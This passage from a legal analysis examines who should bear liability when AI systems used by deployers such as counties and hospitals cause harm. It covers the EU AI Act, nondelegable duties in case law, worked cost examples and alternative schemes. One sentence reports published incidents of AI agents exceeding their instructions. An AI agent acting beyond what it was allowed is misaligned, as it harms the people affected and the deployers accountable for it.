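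An agency that must follow these instructions has less excuse for signing a contract like Michigan's, which allowed an audit of data security but not of accuracy. But the instructions do not bind states and counties, which bought most of the systems behind the benefits cases.

| Rules | Who enforces them | Can an injured person sue under them? | When the main duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | National authorities and the AI Office | No | December 2027 for Annex III uses |
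| Colorado's 2026 law | State attorney general | No, but discrimination law still applies | January 2027 |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Privacy regulator and attorney general | No | January 2027 |
| California employment regulations | State Civil Rights Department | Yes, under the state's discrimination law | October 2025 |
| Federal memoranda | Agencies themselves, overseen by OMB | No | October 2025 for new contracts, April 2026 for high-impact uses |

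No one had been penalized under the first three sets of rules by early December 2026, because their main duties had not started. Nobody yet knows, for example, whether a European regulator would fine a deployer that monitored a system badly but hurt no one.

### Completed documents and false ones

Reed and colleagues think the AI Act's detailed procedures encourage box-ticking. A regulator can check that a company tested its system and filed the documents without judging whether the tests were any good. Whether the procedures make anyone safer then depends on how well legislators predicted, years earlier, what would go wrong.

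British online safety law requires platforms to assess the risks of their services. The regulator, Ofcom, reviewed the first year's assessments and found that many left out important information about governance and did not clearly identify who was responsible for the process. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that many deployers preparing for the AI Act see compliance as the vendor's job, though this is one adviser's experience from before the postponement.

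The home-care county could file the integrator's manual unread, appoint a trained supervisor, store the logs for six months and complete its rights assessment without checking a single score against the applicant it described. An applicant who later sued could still use the logs to show what the product had recommended. If the manual gave the error rates, the county would also find it very hard to say that nobody could have known.

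Overlapping laws strengthen the incentive to do little monitoring. In an example from Reed and colleagues, a bank that finds bias while monitoring for its financial regulator may also have a problem under the AI Act and data protection law.

A deployer has a better excuse if the provider gave it false information. Suppose the manual gives the product's error rate as 2 per cent, and the county follows its instructions, including those on monitoring. If the true rate is 12 per cent, the provider has broken Article 13 and the county may have done nothing wrong. But that excuse ends once the county has good evidence that the manual is wrong. If nurses check 100 randomly chosen scores and find 12 wrong, the county has reason to suspend the product, because the chance of a result that bad with a 2 per cent error rate is less than one in a million.

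A provider's silence about a risk also doesn't excuse a deployer when the risk is well known enough. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that because incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have been published, deployers ought to know this kind of harm can happen, even if the manual doesn't mention it.

### Who should answer to the regulator

Reed and colleagues' July 2026 paper also proposes how to divide responsibility along the supply chain for AI agents, which choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. The deployer would remain primarily responsible because it controls the service in which the agent acts on its behalf. Regulators would also hold each supplier to account according to its knowledge, its control, its contribution to the risk and its ability to prevent harm. The suppliers' responsibility is not meant to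 reduce the deployer's.

Regulators could do this partly through the deployer's contracts. Britain's financial regulator already requires firms to ensure that their outsourcing suppliers disclose important developments and give access for audits. Large suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. A single county has much less bargaining power than Britain's financial firms, but a rule binding every county would give suppliers a similar reason to change their standard terms.

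Regulators could also supervise suppliers directly. Since 2025 the UK Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves every year and take part in tests of how they would handle an incident. Reed and colleagues accept that direct supervision could cause conflict when the supplier is foreign, and that several countries might impose contradictory rules on the same company. Because the UK regime is designed to protect financial stability, it would do little for a borrower rejected by a faulty model.

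They suggest that the AI's decisions should be at least as good as a person's would be in the same situation. A deployer could test this without understanding how the system works, by having experienced staff decide a sample of the same cases and comparing the results. The test would be less useful for a task that people already do badly, or for a system that does well on average but badly for one group.

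Microsoft, a major AI supplier, helped fund the research. A supplier might welcome the conclusion that its customers should stay primarily responsible, but would have less reason to welcome the proposals to regulate suppliers. The paper gives reasons for both the conclusion and the proposals.

A bigger problem is that the paper objects to making deployers liable for risks they can't understand or control, yet would still have regulators pursue them first. It also doesn't explain how to weigh contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm when these factors would make different companies responsible. In the hypothetical sepsis case, the speech company introduced the fault, the company running the electronic records was best placed to notice it, and the hospitals could only stop using the software. The regulator would still go to the hospitals first under this proposal.

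## Nondelegable duties and the case for and against them

Private law has long had a rule with a similar effect to Reed and colleagues' proposal that regulators go to the deployer first. An organisation that owes a nondelegable duty can hire a contractor to do the work, but it stays liable if the contractor is careless, even if it chose the contractor well. A deployer with such a duty cannot escape that liability by showing that it could not understand its vendor's system.

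### The usual rule and its exceptions

Employers are liable for what their employees do carelessly at work, a rule called vicarious liability. People who hire an independent contractor are usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness. If a family hires a removal firm and the firm's driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the firm but not the family, unless the family was itself careless, for example by choosing a firm that it knew used unlicensed drivers.

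This rule is section 409 of the 1965 Restatement (Second) of Torts, and the next twenty sections contain exceptions to it. In 1937 a Minnesota court said the rule mattered mainly as a "preamble to the catalog of its exceptions" (quoted in Haynes Boone's *Construction Law Practice Tip*). Sections 416 to 429 deal with nondelegable duties. The table gives the main ones, with hypothetical AI examples.

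| Section | Who stays liable for a contractor's carelessness | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 416 and 427 | Someone who hires a contractor for work that is dangerous without special precautions | A hospital that hires a firm to run heavy delivery robots in its corridors |
| 422 | A landowner who hires a contractor to build or repair something | A shop whose contractor installs AI-controlled doors that close on people |
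| 423 | Someone whose equipment could kill or badly injure people if poorly maintained | The owner of a driverless taxi whose contractor botches a software update |
| 424 | Someone whom the law requires to take particular safety precautions | A deployer whose vendor does legally required safety monitoring badly |
| 428 | A business that needs a public franchise for a risky activity | A driverless bus company that hires another firm to supervise its buses remotely |
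| 429 | Someone whose customers reasonably think it provides a service itself | A hospital whose patients don't know that an outside company reads their scans |

Most of these exceptions cover only physical harm, so they would not help a home-care applicant whose losses are purely financial. Section 424 has broader wording, but it applies only where a law requires specific precautions for people's safety, and a law requiring accurate benefit scores might not qualify.

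### Badly repaired brakes

In *Maloney v. Rath* (California Supreme Court, 1968), Ramona Rath hit the car in front of her because her brakes failed. A mechanic had overhauled them three months earlier and fitted a hose badly, so that it rubbed against a wheel. He had inspected and repaired the car again two weeks before the crash, after a different accident, but had done nothing to the brakes. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic could have spotted the problem.

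Kathleen Maloney, the other driver, argued that Rath should be strictly liable or, alternatively, that Rath's duty to maintain her brakes should be nondelegable. Chief Justice Roger Traynor rejected strict liability because many accidents have several causes. For example, a pedestrian might trip on broken pavement and make one driver swerve into another who was speeding. Negligence law already has rules for such cases, and strict liability would need new ones.

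But Traynor agreed that Rath's duty to keep her brakes working was nondelegable. California's vehicle code required working brakes, and brake failure can kill people. Rath benefited from the car and chose the mechanic. She could have chosen one who could pay for his mistakes, or asked him for an indemnity, and insurance was a proper cost of driving. The court sent the case back to decide only how much she owed.

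Rath's reasonable ignorance of the fault did not protect her, but Maloney's claim still depended on the mechanic having been careless. Traynor explained that a nondelegable duty is not "a substitute for liability based on negligence". It gives the victim another person to collect from when a contractor has been negligent. Under strict liability, Rath would have owed Maloney damages even if the mechanic had done everything right.

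The California Supreme Court decided *Clark v. Dziabas* (1968) on the same day. Bodo Dziabas's brakes had also failed without warning, because someone had soldered a hydraulic line badly. Nobody knew who had done it or when. The court held that Dziabas had to prove both that he had been careful and that the failure was not caused by carelessness at either of the two businesses that had worked on his brakes. It also gave him a chance to show that the defect was there before he bought the car and that a reasonable inspection would not have found it, in which case he would not have breached his duty to maintain the brakes.

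Normally the injured person has to prove negligence. Dziabas had to disprove it because breaking a safety law creates a presumption of negligence in California.

### A school swimming lesson

The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), also known as *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association*. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson and suffered a serious brain injury. The council responsible for her school had hired an independent business to run the lessons. Two lower courts rejected her argument that the council was liable if the swimming teacher or lifeguard had been careless. The Supreme Court accepted it and sent the case back for a trial of the facts.

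Lord Sumption wrote that, leaving aside dangerous work and hazards on the highway, cases of nondelegable duty have five features:

1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant, as patients, children, prisoners and care-home residents are.
2. An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect her.
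3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or gives it to someone else.
4. The defendant has handed over a function that is an integral part of its duty, along with the care or control of the claimant that goes with it.
5. The contractor was negligent in performing that function, not in some side matter.

Lady Hale illustrated the point with three girls injured in careless swimming lessons. One attends a private school, which owes her care under a contract. Another attends a council school that employs its own swimming teachers, so the council is vicariously liable. The third attends a state-funded school that has hired a contractor to teach swimming. Hale thought ordinary people would be puzzled if only the third girl could not sue her school.

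Sumption wanted to stop the exception "from eating up the rule". Under these criteria, a risky activity is not enough to create a nondelegable duty. A school is also not liable for a contractor's carelessness if its own duty was only to arrange a service. He approved an earlier decision that a council was not liable for a careless taxi firm, because the council's duty was only to arrange and pay for children's journeys to school.

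A hospital that uses an AI tool to diagnose its patients fits the five features well, but the home-care county fits them less well. Its applicant is vulnerable and has no say in the choice of software. But she lives in her own home, and the integrator that calculates her score does not take charge of her as a swimming teacher takes charge of a child. The county could also say that its job was only to arrange care. Her best answer is that assessing her needs is the county's own job, which it handed to the integrator. An employer screening job applicants or a landlord screening prospective tenants is a much poorer fit, because those people are not yet in its care.

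A California county could not escape liability for a contractor's conduct simply because it is a public body. According to a California Supreme Court opinion, the state's Government Code makes a public body liable for its contractor if a private person who undertook the same work would be. That comparison is easy to make for road repairs but harder for benefit assessments, which few private people carry out.

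### Who has extended the doctrine to AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement includes an example that applies *Woodland* to an NHS trust with a faulty diagnostic tool. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains that diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken responsibility for, so the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer. Vicarious liability would not produce this result, because it makes one person liable for another person's wrong, and an AI system is not a legal person.

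The Taskforce added this discussion after its consultation draft, which covered only vicarious liability, according to Mills & Reeve, a law firm. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement leaves out issues arising from public authorities' use of AI. The statement therefore supports a patient's claim better than the home-care applicant's.

Others have reached similar conclusions about hospitals. Conventus Law's *New world order* considers a patient whose mammogram an AI system has misread. If nobody at the hospital had checked the result, she could argue that the hospital had a nondelegable duty to have the scan read competently. As a last resort, she could try to prove that the hospital was careless in buying the system, but she would need the supplier's evidence and the hospital's audit data. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce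 Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) also expects nondelegable duties to apply to NHS trusts that use AI.

No court appears to have used a nondelegable duty to hold a deployer liable for an AI vendor's carelessness yet. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal did not need such a duty, because it found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care over its chatbot. AI Standard of Care's *FAQ* nonetheless cites the case for the idea that organisations "cannot outsource legal accountability" to AI or its vendor.

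Rick Wagner's argument in Colorado Lawyer also rests on ordinary negligence, so an organisation that sensibly arranged its staff's work around an AI tool would have a defence even if its vendor had been careless. It would not have that defence under a nondelegable duty. People who say that responsibility for AI "cannot be outsourced" often don't say which kind of duty they mean.

### When nobody was careless

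Suppose the integrator tested its product properly, the county monitored the results, and the model still had a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. A nondelegable duty would not help the applicant, because there is no carelessness for which the county could be liable. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict.

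A model that nobody can inspect may still have been testable, though. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce expects courts to look at the data that went into a system and how well its makers tested its output. Courts may also ask whether using AI was reasonable at all. If an integrator knows that errors in home-care scores will be serious and hard to spot, choosing a model it cannot examine may itself be careless.

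The position is less clear if only the laboratory was careless. *Clark* suggests that the county would not be liable, since Dziabas could have avoided liability by showing that someone had soldered the line before he bought the car. English law once treated tools similarly. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a worker lost the sight of an eye when a badly made tool splintered. The House of Lords held that his employer was not liable for the manufacturer's carelessness because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. Parliament reversed that rule for injured employees in 1969, but not for patients or benefit applicants.

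The Taskforce's hospital example, by contrast, seems to treat the developer of the diagnostic tool as having done part of the hospital's job rather than merely selling it equipment. This view is easier to accept for software that makes a diagnosis than for a spanner. But the developer of a general-purpose model inside the software is further removed from the hospital's work, and a court might reasonably see it as a supplier of parts.

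Changing who bears the burden of proof could matter more than settling this question. If the county had to prove that its integrator had been careful, as Dziabas had to prove about his mechanics, missing records would hurt the county rather than the applicant. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes presuming that a system is defective when it causes a foreseeable type of harm. The company could rebut that presumption by showing that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would likewise let a jury infer carelessness from what a model did.

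Combining a presumption like this with a nondelegable duty would make the county liable for faults that its vendor could not explain. If the presumption were nearly impossible to rebut, the county would in practice be strictly liable. A legislature that wants strict liability would do better to say so, because deployers could then insure against it.

### The county's $600,000

Invented numbers make the difference between these rules easier to see. A fault in the home-care product wrongly reduces 40 applicants' hours, and each spends $15,000 on replacement care before anyone notices, for a total loss of $600,000. The integrator carelessly skipped a test that would have found the fault. The county chose the integrator carefully and checked a reasonable sample of scores, but the sample happened to miss the affected applicants. The county's contract lets it recover at most $100,000 from the integrator.

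Under ordinary negligence, the county owes nothing. The applicants can still sue the integrator despite the cap, and it may have to pay the full $600,000. But if the court bars the applicants from recovering purely financial losses from a company they had no contract with, as happened to the people suing the MiDAS companies in Michigan, they bear the entire loss.

Now suppose that the county has a nondelegable duty that covers these losses, and that no immunity protects it. The applicants collect $600,000 from the county. The county recovers $100,000 from the integrator under the contract and bears the other $500,000.

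The county may be able to recover more by claiming contribution, in England under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Since the county did nothing wrong, a court could order the integrator to reimburse all $600,000. But *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) points out that the contract may limit or rule out such a claim. The integrator must also have been liable to the applicants. If it is not legally liable to them for financial losses, the county can rely only on its contract.

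| What happened | Rule | Applicants bear | County bears | Integrator bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator careless and liable to the applicants | Ordinary negligence | $0 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Integrator careless but not liable for financial losses | Ordinary negligence | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Integrator careless, and the cap limits all the county's claims | Nondelegable duty | $0 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
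| Integrator careless and liable to the applicants, with no cap on contribution | Nondelegable duty | $0 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Integrator careless and bankrupt, with no insurance | Nondelegable duty | $0 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Nobody careless | Either | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |

The first row could change if the county had agreed to indemnify the integrator for claims arising from the county's use of the product. If the wording was broad enough to cover the integrator's own carelessness, the county could have to reimburse the integrator for all $600,000. A county can therefore take on much of the burden of a nondelegable duty by contract without noticing.

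The rules also affect whether anyone runs the missing test. Suppose the test costs $50,000, and one such product in five has a fault this serious. The test is worth running, because it prevents an expected loss of $120,000. An integrator that expects to pay no more than the $100,000 cap will skip it, because its expected liability is at most $20,000.

Under the nondelegable duty with the cap, the county's expected cost is $100,000, so it would save money by paying the integrator an extra $50,000 to run the test. Under ordinary negligence, the county has no such reason to pay if buying the product without the test counts as reasonable care. The duty is therefore most useful when the integrator would otherwise escape liability. But a county that doesn't know enough about the product to ask for the right test will just face a large bill later.

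Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses economics of this kind to ask which liability rules would benefit society most. Herbosch concludes that AI mostly resembles other products and needs only targeted changes to tort law. For example, uncertainty about whether an AI system caused an injury is much like uncertainty about whether better medical treatment would have saved a patient. Herbosch also contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a patient who does not know that a hospital is using AI on her. The home-care applicant is more like the patient. She cannot switch to another product or demand a lower price for a riskier one, so somebody else must have the incentive to look for faults.

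### Objections to the duty

A rural clinic cannot examine the model inside its diagnostic software. Mondaq's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* describes businesses left responsible for AI failures that they "cannot fully audit, control, or understand". But Rath could not examine her brakes either, and the court still expected her to choose a mechanic, insure herself and pay if he was careless. The comparison is a little unfair to the clinic, because drivers have many mechanics to choose from, while the clinic may find only two suppliers with nearly identical contracts. That may justify helping the clinic with buying and insurance, but it is not a reason to leave its patients uncompensated when patients at a large hospital would be paid.

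Another worry is that developers will take less care if deployers have to pay. But a nondelegable duty does not release the developer, which the victim and the deployer can both still sue. According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. The worry is more serious for laboratories that make general-purpose models, because they probably owe the victim nothing for uses they could not foresee, and the deployer then cannot get contribution from them.

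Contractual liability caps leave the deployer out of pocket and also weaken the developer's incentives. Considering the basic problem in 1881, the English judge Lord Blackburn wrote that someone with a nondelegable duty may bargain for an indemnity from a contractor but cannot use that bargain to escape liability to the people injured. This is fair to the victims, who had no part in the bargain, but less comforting to a deployer with little bargaining power.

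Bishop and Richards-Gaskin say that contracts will be the most important source of rules about AI liability in most commercial settings, and Clyde & Co stresses indemnities when hospitals buy AI. A legislature that creates a nondelegable duty could also stop vendors from capping contribution claims that arise from the vendors' own carelessness. The county in the example could then recover up to $600,000 instead of $100,000, if the vendor was solvent and liable to the applicants.

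If the vendor has no insurance, contribution may be worthless. The legal scholar Glanville Williams argued in 1956 that only the person at fault should pay, partly because contractors were often richer than the people who hired them. Hale replied in *Woodland* that large organisations now often outsource work to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. In that case, the swimming contractor and some of the teachers were uninsured, according to Bevan Brittan's *Woodland v Essex County Council*. The California Supreme Court similarly made road hauliers' duties nondelegable in *Eli v. Murphy* (1952) to protect the public from "financially irresponsible contractors".

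AI supply chains include both kinds of contractor. A laboratory may be far richer than the county that uses its model, while the integrator between them may have 12 employees and no assets. A nondelegable duty lets victims recover damages from the deployer when the integrator cannot pay. Small deployers may also be unable to pay, so they would probably need compulsory insurance, as drivers do.

The last objection is that deployers might give up useful systems. Hale and Sumption answered a similar complaint about schools by pointing out that schools used to employ most of the staff whose work they now outsource. Schools were liable when those staff were careless, so a nondelegable duty did not greatly increase their potential long-run liability. A county whose own nurses assess applicants may similarly be liable when a nurse is careless. If buying software removed that liability, the county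 would have a reason to automate even if the software did the job worse.

Software does create a larger risk in one respect, because a careless integrator can misjudge every applicant in the county on the same day, not just the people a careless nurse would see. Losses that occur together are harder to insure. Sumption also accepted that courts should avoid putting unreasonable financial burdens on critical public services.

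Herbosch identifies a further difficulty, benefit externalisation, in which the party using an AI system may be liable for its harm while other people receive most of its benefits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each year a scanning tool saves patients $900,000 in avoided illness and the hospital $100,000 in staff time, while its vendor's careless mistakes cost other patients $200,000. The tool produces a net benefit of $800,000, but a hospital that had to pay for all the mistakes and could recover nothing from the vendor would lose $100,000 and might stop using it.

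This argument is a good one for subsidising the hospital, perhaps through a public insurance scheme, but it only weakly supports leaving the misdiagnosed patients without compensation while everyone else benefits.

### Shielding users from negligence claims

In *Whodunit?*, Pearson proposes almost the opposite. He would shield the end users of AI from liability for negligence while keeping them liable for intentional or reckless misuse. He argues that people would then use AI without fear of accidental wrongdoing, and that companies would have a reason to detect and filter out careless uses of their systems.

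One of Pearson's examples is an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes a damaging story that an AI system made up. The blogger is a sympathetic defendant with little ability to check how the system works. Pearson's other example is Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who gave a court fake cases from ChatGPT and said he had never imagined that it could make them up. Schwartz has a much weaker claim to protection from liability, because he could have looked up the cases and his client was paying him to know the law.

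If the shield covered organisations, the county would owe nothing for ignoring its nurses' complaints through ordinary carelessness. The applicants would have to recover their $600,000 from the integrator or the laboratory, and might fail for the reasons in the second row of the table. The county would also have a financial reason not to learn more, because knowing about a serious risk could turn its negligence into recklessness, which the shield doesn't cover. Pearson's shield makes more sense for private individuals than for organisations that use AI to make decisions about other people.

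### Common enterprises and market shares

Common-enterprise liability would treat the companies in a supply chain as one group. In 2014, the law professor David Vladeck suggested a version for driverless cars, in which the companies behind a car would share liability without anyone having to determine which was at fault. Under such a rule, the home-care applicants could collect $600,000 from the laboratory, the integrator or the county, much as they could under the joint liability in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill. If the three split the cost equally, each would pay $200,000.

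This avoids the problem of faults that arise from several companies' combined work. But it can make a careful laboratory pay for harm caused by an integrator it has barely heard of. A nondelegable duty is easier to justify, because the county chose the integrator and took on a responsibility to the applicants.

Existing American law on acting together is also much narrower than Vladeck's idea. Section 876 of the Restatement covers people who pursue a common plan, or who substantially help someone they know to be breaching a duty. A person who substantially helps to cause the harm without that knowledge can be liable only if her own conduct breaches a duty to the victim. A careful county that didn't know its integrator had skipped a test would probably not be liable, so its ignorance would again be a defence.

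In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) examines whether existing tort doctrines, including market share liability, can deal with AI. California's courts developed market share liability in 1980 for women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and the women could not prove which company's version their mothers had taken, so each company could be liable in proportion to its market share.

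The doctrine would suit only an unusual AI case. It would apply if, for example, the integrator sent requests to three laboratories' models, all with the same fault, and kept no record of which model scored which applicant. If the laboratories had 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market, they would owe $300,000, $180,000 and $120,000 respectively. Usually, though, people know whose model it was but not why it went wrong, and market shares don't help explain the failure.

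### Shared funds

Hilbert suggests several existing schemes as models for cases where many companies contributed to a harm. Under Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, companies that contributed to the pollution must pay unless they can show that they should not. A tax on each dose pays for the American vaccine injury fund, and about 60 per cent of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. All nuclear operators must pay into a common insurance pool.

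Superfund mainly helps to decide which companies pay, while the vaccine fund compensates victims without requiring them to prove fault. A fund like the vaccine fund for benefit algorithms could compensate the home-care applicants even if nobody had been careless, which a nondelegable duty cannot do. If 300 counties each paid $4,000, the fund would collect $1.2 million a year, enough to cover two faults of this size.

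A flat charge gives a careless county no reason to improve, since it pays the same as a careful one. The fund could charge more to counties with many claims, but counties that never looked for errors might have the fewest claims and so pay the least. Someone would also have to define a wrong score, and it is harder to tell that a person should have had 40 hours of care instead of 20 than that she had a severe reaction to a vaccine. Hilbert sees such funds as adding to fault-based liability rather than replacing it.

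### Tracing decisions to people

Hilbert mainly proposes tracing an AI system's harm back to human decisions. He divides the life of a system into choosing its objective, training it, deploying it, using it, and watching for harm afterwards. Identifiable people make choices at each stage, and their responsibility depends on how specific their intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The die's maker chooses the odds, though not any particular roll, and can be responsible for making a dangerous result too likely.

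Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, similarly warns that calling AI autonomous or unexplainable can mislead people about liability law. Kim thinks the main difficulty is that so many people are involved in the links between human conduct and harm. This usefully corrects the idea that no one is responsible for an unpredictable system. It also shows why tracing decisions can be expensive, since the people involved may work for different companies, each with its own records and lawyers.

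Hilbert overstates the evidence that American courts are already converging on this approach. Of his four main cases, *Garcia* settled before trial, and nobody has yet proved discrimination in *Mobley*. He also describes *Mobley* as holding a company liable for its agent, but the defendant is the alleged agent, and the court has not held anyone liable.

Suppose the tracing succeeds, and a court assigns 10 per cent of the responsibility ($60,000) to the laboratory, 50 per cent ($300,000) to the integrator and 40 per cent ($240,000) to a county that was itself careless. If each owes only its own share and the integrator is bankrupt, the applicants lose $300,000. They will also have spent years learning how three organisations built and used a product that the applicants did not choose.

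Under a nondelegable duty, the applicants could collect the whole $600,000 from the county once they proved that the integrator was careless. The county could then use Hilbert's method to argue with the integrator and the laboratory about their shares. It would have a contract with at least one of them, and more money to spend on experts than the applicants have.
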